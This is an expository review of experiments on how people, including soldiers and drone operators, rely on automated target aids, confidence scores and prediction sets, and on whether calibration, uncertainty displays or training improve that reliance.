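A single reliability figure doesn't show which kinds of mistakes an aid makes. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested whether people benefit from knowing this. Seventy people from a university, most of them about 20 years old, searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. In some rounds, an aid drew a rectangle where it detected a mine. The researchers changed the aid's threshold between rounds but kept its accuracy at 83 percent. Each set had 50 images with a mine and 50 without.

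| Aid's setting | Mines flagged | Empty images flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged images with a mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 39 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 87% | 20% |
| Many false alarms | 45 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 79% | 12% |

At the second setting, a flag is less likely to be correct, but the absence of a flag is more likely to be correct. An operator who knows only that the aid is "83 percent reliable" can't adjust for this. Mines are much rarer in real minehunting, so a flag would be far less likely to be correct at either setting.

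The experimenters told half of the participants the false alarm rate before each round. Participants who were not told reported mines more readily when the aid reported one, and their response bias fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The response bias of those who were told hardly changed, from 1.12 to 1.09. They also trusted the aid more, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects. After practice, participants judged 84 percent of the images correctly without the aid and 81 or 82 percent with it.

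The informed group's steadier response bias was not necessarily better. A bias of 0 is neutral, and by that measure both groups were very reluctant to report a mine, although half of the images contained one. If a missed mine and a false alarm are equally bad, the uninformed group moved slightly in the right direction when the aid flagged more images. Telling people the false alarm rate made them less likely to follow the aid's bias, but they were still very reluctant to report mines.

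Army researchers found that false alarms can do more harm than misses in augmented reality, where a headset places symbols over what a soldier sees. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland. Icons marked the tanks with 25 to 100 percent reliability. The errors were misses (tanks without an icon) for some participants and false alarms (houses with a tank icon above them) for the others.

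When the aid left some tanks unmarked, participants never missed more tanks than they did with no icons. They searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves. When the aid showed false icons, even a fairly small share of errors made participants perform worse than they did with no aid. Participants shown false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those whose aid left tanks unmarked, although every tank they missed had an icon above it. They were also twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. As the number of false icons increased, they spent less time on each picture, as if they had given up. False icons harmed performance most when the tanks were distant.

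Part of this gap may come from the experiment's design rather than the false icons, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. At 25 percent reliability, the pictures with missing icons contained 36 tanks, nine of them marked, while the pictures with false icons contained nine tanks and 27 marked houses. But a detector that raises many false alarms in real use often does so because targets are rare, so soldiers would face rare targets and false alarms together.

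Both groups trusted their aids about equally, so participants seem not to have noticed how much the false icons were hurting their performance. Monfort and colleagues warn that if soldiers can adjust the threshold, one who is afraid of missing a tank will naturally lower it to get more alerts, and may then miss more tanks because of the added false alerts. They recommend limiting soldiers' control over the threshold, training them, or both.

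### Stated trust and actual use

People's ratings of their trust in a system, which course evaluations often collect, are a poor guide to whether they will use it well. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues gave 22 Army drone operators an hour-long mission in a flight simulator. An aid alerted them to enemy armoured personnel carriers, and they had to check each alert. The aid was 90 percent accurate for half of the operators and 70 percent accurate for the other half. Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, although the less accurate aid produced three times as many false alerts.

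Operators with the better aid did agree more strongly that it was consistent, and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. They may therefore have noticed that it was better without trusting it more overall. Because of the pandemic, the study had far fewer than the 34 operators planned, and it reports their stated trust, not how often they followed the alerts. The gap in trust between the two aids was widest among the most tired operators, but with 22 people divided by aid and by three levels of fatigue, that result could easily be chance.

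*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), an Army report numbered for 2026, measured how much aviators used automation. Seventeen Army aviators, with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours, handled four tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any of the tasks to automation, which was 70 percent reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two. They used it about equally at both levels. Neither their general attitude to automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used it. Workload mattered more, since aviators under greater strain were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on.

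The aviators may have been sensible to use the automation heavily at both levels, because their scores rose by about one point for every 10 percent more use. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators found 70 percent good enough. They also describe no briefing that told the aviators which level was in force, and with 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in use. The tasks did not involve identifying targets, where the extra errors of a 70 percent aid could kill someone. The study is better evidence about questionnaires than about how operators would treat a target classifier. To find out whether operators rely on a classifier appropriately, an examiner has to watch what they do when it is right and when it is wrong.

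Tiredness may affect people's confidence in their own answers even if it doesn't change how they use an aid. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), people searched for undersea threats with automatic cues. They used the cues reasonably well whether tired or alert, but when alert they found no more threats with the cues than without them. When tired, they became more confident about their false alarms.

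### Showing reliability on the display

If people forget a reliability figure or can't estimate one, designers can display it. The Canadian project tried this in a third experiment, which Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson published in 2011. They compared a symbol that broke up and dimmed as the aid became less reliable with a chart that showed reliability as a proportion. They also compared showing the aid's answer and its reliability in one graphic with showing them separately. Bryant reports that participants told friends from enemies better with the fading symbol, and relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined display. When the two are separate, a hurried soldier can read the answer and skip the reliability.

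Uncertainty is hard to show in a box drawn around a distant person. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, explain that people intuitively read blur as uncertainty, but a blurred or transparent box is harder to see. A separate chart beside the box adds clutter, and even experts often misread common formats such as error bars.

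Gardony and colleagues adapted hypothetical outcome plots, which show uncertainty as a rapid series of possible outcomes. A 70 percent chance that someone is an enemy could appear as a series of frames in which about seven in ten show an enemy. Viewers get a sense of the odds from how often each outcome appears, without having to interpret a percentage. In their version, each frame showed a new estimate between "100% friendly" and "100% enemy", ten times a second, as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots above the box. The estimates were less accurate and varied more when the target was far away, and they settled as it came closer.

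Thirty-six active-duty soldiers tried these displays in virtual reality, and the analysis kept 29 of them. A figure walked toward them down a street, and they decided from its camouflage pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. The displays had little effect on the overall number of errors, but they changed which errors soldiers made about distant figures with a clear pattern. With only a box, soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy, and about 18 percent of their "enemy" answers were wrong. The row of dots and the bar both removed this caution. With the dots, about 33 percent of "enemy" answers were wrong, while "friend" answers were wrong about as often as with the box alone.

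Gardony and colleagues interpret this as people trusting the display more when they can't see well. The display's estimates were also least accurate at a distance, although trusting a second source there is reasonable in principle. The soldiers usually answered within a few seconds, which may be too short to notice how much the dots were jumping. The two error rates are rough, with plausible ranges of 6 to 34 percent and 20 to 47 percent, so the display may have done less harm than it appears. An army that adds an uncertainty display should still test whether soldiers shoot more friends with it, as well as whether they like it.

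### Prediction sets

A classifier can also show uncertainty by giving more than one label. A prediction set is a list of labels built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent of the time. The operator might see "tank" when the evidence is clear and "tank or infantry fighting vehicle" when it isn't. The usual way to build these sets, conformal prediction, works with almost any classifier.

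Suppose a developer has 99 labelled images that the classifier didn't train on. For each of them, the developer calculates

strangeness = 1 − score of the true label

An image of a tank that scores 0.84 for "tank" has a strangeness of 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. The developer then sorts the 99 strangeness values from lowest to highest and takes the 95th. If that value is 0.90, each new image gets every label that scores at least 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. An image that scores 0.84 for tank, 0.11 for infantry fighting vehicle and 0.04 for truck gets the set "tank or infantry fighting vehicle". An image that scores 0.98 for tank gets "tank" alone.

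The guarantee holds because, if the new image is the same kind of image as the other 99, its strangeness is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the rule puts its true label on the list. In general, for n labelled images and an accepted error rate of α, the developer takes the value at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The scores don't have to be calibrated. If the classifier is overconfident, true labels will sometimes get very low scores, and the procedure then lists more labels.

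The 95 percent is an average over all images, which makes it easy to misread. For example, an aid with only the labels "friend" and "enemy" might list both in 600 of 1,000 cases and give a single label in the other 400. Listing both always includes the true label, but it means much the same as "unknown". If the aid's answers include the true label in 95 percent of all cases, the 50 errors are all among the 400 single labels, so a single label is wrong 12.5 percent of the time. A soldier who applies the 95 percent guarantee to a single "enemy" label will be too sure.

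Experiments with the general public suggest that prediction sets can help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people answered more accurately with these sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the correct answer equally often. People can judge how uncertain the model is from the length of a set, but not from a fixed-length list. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results from a large online experiment. On easy images, sets were no better than showing the model's top label or its few best guesses, and sometimes worse. They helped most on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were short.

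Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, went further and made people choose from the set of labels the software offered. The 2,751 people in their study did better under this rule than when they could choose any label. The rule may suit a task with a fixed list of answers and familiar images. In targeting, an operator who saw a combine harvester could not say so if the software offered only "tank" or "truck".

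The guarantee fails under distribution shift because a new image is no longer the same kind of image as the 99. Suppose the developers of the missile detector in Simpson's test had built sets from oblique images with the threshold of 0.10, and the detector then gave a wrong label 95 percent on an overhead image. The true label could score at most 5 percent, so it would not be on the list. The operator would see only the wrong label, and a single label is supposed to indicate high confidence. The classifier with three vehicle labels would always list at least one of them for a combine harvester, because its highest score is never below 33 percent.

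A change in the mix of targets alone can break the guarantee. Suppose the sets include the correct label for 98 percent of tanks but only 68 percent of trucks. If nine vehicles in ten are tanks, the overall rate is the guaranteed 95 percent. If the enemy loses most of its tanks and half the remaining vehicles are trucks, the rate drops to 83 percent, even though the images of each type look the same as before. Developers can set a separate threshold for each type, which protects against this change but requires enough labelled images of every type. For a new sensor or landscape, they need labelled images from the new conditions, just as they do to recalibrate a score.

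## How people act on confidence scores that are too high or too low

Labelling images from a new sensor or landscape takes time, and until someone has done it, operators have to work with scores that may be too high or too low. They might notice and adjust. If they take the scores at face value, they will accept bad advice from an overconfident system and reject good advice from an underconfident one. Most experiments on how people respond to such scores used paid online volunteers and harmless tasks.

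### Scores ten points off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 126 people each for *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants looked at a photograph from New York, Chicago or San Francisco and named the city. An AI then gave its own answer with a confidence percentage, and participants could change theirs. The "AI" was a script that was right about 70 percent of the photographs, compared with 65 percent for people working alone.

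Only the scores differed between groups. They averaged 60 percent for a third of the participants, 70 percent for another third and 80 percent for the rest, and a single score could be up to 15 percentage points above or below the group's average. Participants practised on ten photographs, filled in a questionnaire and then judged 30 more photographs without learning the right answers.

In the first experiment, participants had no help in judging the scores. After the practice round, 26 percent of those shown inflated scores recognised that the AI was overconfident, and 29 percent of those shown low scores recognised that it was underconfident. The questionnaire offered three choices, so random guessing would have done slightly better. Participants had little way to tell, because they could compare the AI only with their own guesses. Even if they had known the right answers, the gap between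 80 and 70 percent is only one extra mistake in ten photographs. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a more extreme case from conversations with a chatbot. Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong every time persuaded people as well as one that had always been right.

The scores still changed what participants did. In the table, overreliance is the share of wrong advice they switched to, and underreliance is the share of right advice they did not switch to. The last column shows how much more accurate their final answers were than their first ones.

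| Experiment | Average score | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, no help | 60% (too low) | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| First, no help | 70% (matches accuracy) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| First, no help | 80% (too high) | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Second, with warning and feedback | 60% (too low) | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| Second, with warning and feedback | 70% (matches accuracy) | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
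| Second, with warning and feedback | 80% (too high) | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, people followed more wrong advice when the scores were too high and passed up more correct advice when the scores were too low. In both cases, they lost about two fifths of the benefit they would have had from calibrated scores. Their accuracy was still roughly 72 percent, slightly better than they or the AI achieved alone. The underreliance rates are all high, but they may overstate the problem because they seem to include photographs on which the participant agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to switch.

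Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice without a score, so the results can't show whether hiding a bad score works better than displaying it.

### Why a warning did not help

In the second experiment, participants read before the practice round that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. After each of the ten practice photographs, they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end of the round they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. This time, 74 percent of those given inflated scores and 76 percent of those given scores that were too low correctly described the problem.

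Among people shown inflated scores, the warning reduced overreliance from 41 to 32 percent but raised underreliance from 73 to 80 percent. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photographs and wrong on nine. By these rates, the average participant switched to right advice 5.6 times and to wrong advice 3.7 times without the warning, and 4.1 and 2.8 times with it. The warning therefore prevented about one bad switch and one and a half good ones per person, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. Among people shown scores that were too low, the warning did not significantly change any measure of behaviour.

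A person who knows that a score is inflated still doesn't know which advice is wrong. When two answers conflict and their mistakes are independent, the better choice is the one more likely to be right. Suppose the AI displays 80 percent but its true chance of being right is 70 percent. A participant who is 60 percent sure of a different city should switch, and one who is 90 percent sure should not, whether or not they have been warned that the score is inflated. The warning should change the decision only for people who are between 70 and 80 percent sure. Yet participants who were warned gave way to the AI in 46 percent of disagreements, compared with 70 percent without the warning. They also rated their trust in its predictions at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2, although the predictions were equally accurate.

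The wording of the warning may have made this worse. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90 percent and is right 70 percent of the time, a gap of 20 points. The real gap was ten. A participant who subtracted 20 points from a score of 80 would have put the AI at 60 percent, below the 65 percent that people achieved alone, and would have had good reason to ignore it. Feedback on only ten photographs gave participants little chance to correct that impression.

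The scores may also have contained little information about which advice was right. Li and colleagues call an AI calibrated if its average score equals its accuracy, which is a weaker condition than the usual one. They do not say that right answers got higher scores than wrong ones. If the scores varied at random around the average, no correction could have helped people decide which advice to follow.

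Li and Steyvers (2026) found in *Learning to Trust* that people can learn to discount an overconfident AI when given feedback on each of 50 trials. But in that task the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and participants had no opinion of their own to weigh against the scores.

The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker than the comparisons within each, because Li and colleagues assigned people at random to a type of score but recruited separately for the second experiment. In the groups with inflated scores, 36 percent of those who got the warning had a master's degree, compared with 12 percent of those who got no warning.

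### What people take the number to mean

An operator can correct a score only after understanding what it measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs with confidence labels and percentages. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. The paper also lists agreement among sources as an interpretation. One participant believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between interpretations during their interview.

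These readings would lead to different actions at a targeting screen. An operator who takes "tank, 85%" as the chance that the label is right expects about one such label in seven to be wrong and may want a second look. An operator who thinks the software or an analyst has already checked the label will see less need for one. Reading the score as a measure of agreement would be correct on a system that displays the votes of an ensemble. Interviews with eight young chatbot users can't show how common each reading is among soldiers, but the display in those interviews, like those on many military systems, gave a percentage with no explanation.

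Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some versions indicated high confidence and others low, either in words or as 85 and 30 percent. People rated the answers only slightly more accurate with high confidence (3.77 out of 5) than with low (3.62). Learning afterwards whether the answer was right mattered far more than any indicator, raising trust by about half a point if it was right and lowering it by 1.4 points if it was wrong.

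These participants rated one picture and made no decisions, so the small effect doesn't contradict the larger one Li and colleagues found over 30 decisions. The small effect does suggest that people judge a system mainly by its mistakes, which is a problem when nobody tells them about those mistakes.

### Following the score without deciding better

Even people who read a calibrated score correctly may not make better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The model's scores closely matched how often it was right. The display showed how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people, without using the word "confidence". This wording rules out most of the misreadings above.

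Workers who saw the scores followed the model more often when the score was above 80 percent, as designers hope people will, while those who saw no scores followed it about equally often at every level. This held even when following the model meant letting it decide without seeing its answer. But the workers who saw scores gave final answers that were no more accurate than those of workers who didn't.

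Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people and the model finding the same cases hard. People were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent. People who relied on their own judgement because of a low score did no better than the model, and when the score was high the two mostly agreed anyway. An operator who looks at the same grainy image as the detector has a similar problem, because a tank that fills only a few pixels is hard for both to identify. A score should be more useful to someone with other evidence, such as a second sensor. Zhang and colleagues gave people a small advantage of this kind by withholding marital status from the model in half of the conditions, but it made no clear difference. With only nine people in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

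Other studies disagree about how much people attend to scores. According to Nizri and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy substantially affected trust, while the confidence attached to each prediction had little effect. Li and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that high scores make people believe a prediction more. Both can be true, since someone can find one prediction more believable without changing their view of the model. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and AI answering questions together and found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent.

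People sometimes resist a confident AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read stories, such as insurance claims about car accidents, along with an AI's verdict on whether each was a lie. The verdict appeared on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants marked their own judgement on a second slider. Their judgements differed more from the AI's when the AI was more confident.

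Part of that result is arithmetic, because someone who ignores the AI and leaves the slider in the middle is 5 points from a weak verdict and 45 from a strong one. That applies equally to verdicts of truth and of lying, but participants moved accusations of lying an average of 19 points toward the truth and verdicts of truth only 5 points toward a lie. Their changes made the verdicts worse when the AI was good. An AI with 89 percent accuracy ranked a random true story above a random lie about 90 percent of the time, while participants who adjusted its verdicts ranked the pair correctly only 76 percent of the time.

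Loconte and colleagues suggest that people usually assume others are honest and are reluctant to call someone a liar because of the social consequences. Labelling a person "hostile" is also an accusation, but a soldier who expects an ambush may be much more willing to believe it. How people respond to a high score therefore depends on what the score is for, and an experiment with photographs of cities can't establish how they respond to a label that could get someone killed.

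### Adjusting scores to how people weigh chances

Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibration changes what people do. They used the rain forecaster whose calibration error had fallen from about 9 points to less than 1, and a similar model that predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. In the rain experiment, 150 people saw forecasts for 20 days, rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. In the loan experiment, 175 people acted as loan officers and earned or lost up to ten cents on each decision.

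Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's actions followed the forecasts. Nizri and colleagues therefore added a correction from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks. According to this theory, people treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. The usual formula for the chance that a person perceives is

perceived chance = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

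Here p is the stated chance and γ measures how strong the distortion is. Nizri and colleagues took a γ of 0.71 from an earlier survey of Americans. At that value, people treat a stated 90 percent as about 79 percent and a stated 10 percent as about 17 percent. The correction applies the formula in reverse so that people will perceive roughly the calibrated number. The screen shows a calibrated 80 percent as more than 90 percent and a calibrated 20 percent as about 13 percent.

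In both experiments, people's actions followed the forecasts significantly more closely with this correction than with calibrated scores alone. More extreme numbers do not fully explain the difference, because actions followed the forecasts much less in a further group that saw the same kind of corrected numbers with outcomes chosen at random. People reported about the same trust in all the methods except the random one.

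The measure was the correlation between forecasts and actions. A correlation doesn't change if every score is ten points too high, so it can't detect the kind of error that Li and colleagues introduced. It also doesn't measure whether decisions were good. Someone planning a wedding may sensibly move it indoors whether the chance of rain is 30 or 90 percent, which would lower the correlation. For an operator, the correction also means that the number on the screen is no longer the chance of being right. If a commander requires 90 percent for a strike, a detection with a true chance of 80 percent would pass once the correction raised its score to 90.

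### When inflated scores improve accuracy

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) provides the strongest evidence against simply calibrating the display. People answered two-option questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes, and marked on a slider how sure they were. They then saw advice on the same slider and could revise their answer. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80 percent of the time and roughly calibrated.

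Participants knew that the advice was right 80 percent of the time, but they adjusted their answers in only 35 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the task. Their accuracy rose from 64 to 76 percent on paintings and by 3 to 6 percentage points on the other tasks. In every task, they would have done better by always following the advice.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then trained a model of how people respond to advice and used it to find the scores that would lead to the most accurate final answers. They changed the scores by a formula that can be written in terms of the odds that the advice is right:

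displayed odds = e^β × (original odds)^α

With α and β both set to 1, for example, advice at 60 percent appears as 80 percent, and advice at 80 percent appears as 92 percent. The recommended answer and the order of the scores stay the same. In tests with hundreds of people across the four tasks, people gave more accurate final answers when they saw such inflated scores than when they saw the original ones.

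The conditions were different in Li and colleagues' study, where inflated scores reduced accuracy. Vodrahalli's advice was 7 to 16 points more accurate than the participants' first answers, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. Li's AI was only five points more accurate than its participants. Vodrahalli's scores also tended to be lower on difficult questions, and the formula preserved that pattern, so people could still see when the advice was weak. An inflated score can therefore help people who underuse a much better adviser, but it harms those who already follow the adviser about as much as they should.

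A gain in joint accuracy is a poor reason to inflate the scores on a weapon display, because joint accuracy counts a wrongful strike and a missed target as equally bad. The gain also depends on the advice staying accurate. If a change of sensor cut a detector's accuracy from 80 to 25 percent, inflated scores would push operators toward its mistakes. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their altered scores can mislead users and write that the method is not currently suitable for practical use.

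### Calibrated scores that are hard to use

Even a perfectly calibrated score can also keep people from making the best decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved this for people who combine a score with their own judgement. They assume that a reasonable person who acts at one score would also act at a higher one, if nothing else changed. They show that in some situations the best decision rule does not follow this pattern.

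In an invented example, a detector gives each of 200 objects a score of either 60 or 80 percent for "tank". Before seeing the score, an operator decides whether each object looks doubtful or fairly certain.

| Score | Operator's own view | Objects | Tanks | Share that are tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Doubtful | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| 60% | Fairly certain | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 80% | Doubtful | 20 | 8 | 40% |
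| 80% | Fairly certain | 80 | 72 | 90% |

The detector is calibrated, since 60 of the 100 objects scored at 60 percent are tanks, and 80 of the 100 scored at 80 percent. The operator's judgement is useful too. But among the objects the operator doubts, those with the higher score are less likely to be tanks. This could happen if the operator doubts the objects at 60 percent because they are far away, and the objects at 80 percent because they leave no tracks and may be decoys.

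If the operator should forward any object that is more likely than not to be a tank, the best rule is to forward doubtful objects scored at 60 percent and drop doubtful objects scored at 80 percent. This rule gets 144 of the 200 decisions right. Few people would discover it, because it means trusting the detector less when its score is higher. The best rule that avoids this is to forward every object, which gets 140 right.

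Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the scores separately for each level of the operator's own confidence. An object that the operator doubts and that now scores 80 percent would appear as 40 percent, and the operator could again treat a higher score as better evidence. They prove that with such scores a simple rule can be the best or close to it. Operators would have to enter their own judgement before seeing the score, which takes time, and developers would need records of many past judgements with known outcomes.

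The proof shows that such situations exist but not how common they are. Across four tasks in which people made decisions with a classifier's help, decisions tended to be better on tasks where the scores were better aligned with people's own confidence. Other differences among the tasks might explain this.

### From online volunteers to crews under threat

Li and colleagues warn that people may decide more cautiously in military settings than in their experiments. Caution could make a soldier less willing to fire, for fear of hitting a friend, or more willing, for fear of being hit. The volunteers had little to lose. Zhang and colleagues, for example, paid five cents for a right answer and deducted two for a wrong one.

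Overreliance among hurried operators who see the software's label first could easily be higher than the 41 percent that Li and colleagues measured. In the experiments by Li, Zhang and Vodrahalli, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a Maven user sees the software's box first. The volunteers also had time to think, and Zhang's had to wait ten seconds before they could submit.

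A crew that has studied armoured vehicles for years probably knows more about them than the volunteers knew about American streets, and may notice things that the detector can't detect. Such a crew could gain more from calibrated scores than Zhang's participants did. It might also reject good advice out of professional pride, but none of these experiments tested that.

Soldiers would probably also struggle to notice bad scores, because the volunteers' difficulty came mainly from a lack of information. The volunteers did not know which answers were right, so they had almost no way to tell an overconfident AI from a calibrated one. A crew that never learns whether its detections were correct has the same problem. It is much less certain that the effects would be the same size for soldiers. Li's AI was right 70 percent of the time throughout, and its scores were off by a constant ten points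 on average, while a detector in the field may be well calibrated over open ground in the morning and badly overconfident over a snow-covered village by the afternoon.

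## Whether training improves reliance on AI advice

When nobody can recalibrate a detector in time, an army can still try to train the people who use it. The warning in Li and colleagues' second experiment, a very short form of training, hardly improved people's final answers. Other researchers have tried lessons in machine learning, practice on an AI's mistakes, exercises in judging one's own confidence, and better explanations of accuracy figures.

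In most of these experiments, as in Li's, people could change their first answer after seeing the AI's. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the person is right 65 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 questions, they will disagree on about 41. The AI will be right on 28 of those and the person on 13.

| How the person handles the 41 disagreements | Right answers in 100 |
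|---|---|
| Never switches to the AI's answer | 65 |
| Switches in a third of them, at random | 70 |
| Switches in half of them, at random | 72 or 73 |
| Always switches | 80 |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 93 |

A lesson that only makes people more critical of the AI could make them switch to its answer a third of the time instead of half. They would follow less wrong advice but also get fewer answers right. If new conditions cut the AI's accuracy to 40 percent, the same lesson would help, because the person would be right in 39 disagreements and the AI in 14. Whether general caution helps therefore depends on how accurate the AI is at the time. To do better than either they or the AI would alone, people have to learn which advice to reject.

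### Why experience alone teaches slowly

Seeing a detector get a few detections right is weak evidence of how reliable it is. A detector that is right 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of getting five detections in a row right (0.9 to the fifth power), and one that is right 70 percent of the time has a 17 percent chance. An operator who at first thought the two accuracy rates equally likely, and then saw five correct detections, should still think there is a 22 percent chance that the detector is right only 70 percent of the time.

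An operator could wait for 20 detections and call the detector good if at least 17 are right. This rule would reject a 90 percent detector about 13 percent of the time and accept a 70 percent detector about 11 percent of the time. With 40 detections and a pass mark of 33, both errors fall to around 5 percent. Telling a 70 percent detector from an 80 percent one equally well takes about 200 detections, and that ten-point difference is the size of the error in Li's scores. An operator checking whether detections marked 90 percent are right that often can count only those detections, and only while the conditions stay the same.

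These numbers assume that the operator always finds out what the object was, but in combat operators often don't. If they find out for one detection in ten, they need 400 detections to get 40 known outcomes, and those 40 are unlikely to be representative. A crew that dismisses a correct detection usually moves on and never learns of the mistake, so underreliance can continue for a long time without anyone noticing.

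In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin ran three randomised experiments and found that people with little feedback on a model's performance judged it partly by how often it agreed with them on questions they felt sure about. This makes some sense, since people are often right when they feel sure. But a detector that agrees with the crew about tanks parked in the open may still be poor at recognising vehicles half-hidden under trees. And if the crew is confidently wrong about a vehicle, they will trust a correct detector less.

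Feedback after every decision may not be enough either. Green and Chen (2019) had people predict risks, such as whether a loan applicant would repay, with the help of a scoring tool. Participants could not judge how accurate they or the tool were, and did not rely on it more when it performed better. Explanations and feedback on each decision made little difference. These outcomes are hard to predict even with good information, so people learn little from a single result about whether the advice was sound. Operators should learn more from feedback when identifying vehicles, because a closer look can often confirm what the vehicle is.

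People may also be able to tell a good aid from a bad one without knowing how good either is. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) treats ranking aids and estimating their reliability as separate abilities, and examines how both depend on how long people use an aid and how noticeable its errors are. Someone who estimates that a 70 percent reliable aid is 55 percent reliable, and a 90 percent reliable one 70 percent, has ranked them correctly but will probably underuse both. Noticeability matters for target classifiers too, because operators are more likely to remember a barn labelled "tank" than an infantry fighting vehicle labelled "tank".

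### Lessons about how models fail

People do not necessarily become more careful when a model is given unfamiliar data. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that participants in *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) relied on a model more when the data differed from its training data, even though the model performed worse on that data. One possible reason is that the unfamiliar cases also seemed harder to participants, so they relied more on the model.

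*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that Chiang and Yin gave people a short lesson on how a model's performance can vary between kinds of data, and that this reduced their overreliance on the model for unfamiliar data. This is the training result most directly relevant to the failure in Simpson's test.

How people react to cases unfamiliar to the AI also varies with the task. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, had people predict whether defendants would reoffend and guess people's professions from short biographies. They made some cases unfamiliar to the AI, for example by training it on older defendants and testing it on younger ones. In the reoffending task, people agreed with the AI less on unfamiliar cases and followed fewer of its wrong predictions, but in the profession task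 they agreed with it more on unfamiliar cases. An instructor therefore can't assume a class will start out too trusting or too suspicious when conditions change, and would have to test the class to find out.

In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), Chiang and Yin compared tutorials that differed in how interactive they were and how much they covered, then tested people on both familiar and unfamiliar data. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju quote their conclusion that tutorials in a suitable form "can help some people" rely on models more appropriately. A course that helps only some trainees can still raise the class average while others keep following bad advice, so the average is not enough to certify any individual trainee.

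Knowing more about machine learning doesn't reliably keep people from trusting bad advice. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi found in *Misplaced Trust* (2020) that people trusted wrong recommendations even if they knew a lot about machine learning or were shown that the system was not confident. All four kinds of information the experiment gave about the system made people trust its recommendations more. The researchers suggest that skill in mathematics and logic may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning. If they are right, an hour of training on base rates would help an operator more than an hour on how a neural network adjusts its weights.

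Teaching how models work may still be worthwhile. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that people who see software as a black box have no principled way to decide when to rely on it. They propose that schools make well-founded trust an explicit aim of machine-learning lessons. Pupils might sort animal cards by hand, draw their rules as a decision tree and then program it. They have not tested whether this teaching framework improves reliance. It seems most useful for explaining why a model fails outside its training data, which a trainee may remember better after building a small classifier and watching it fail.

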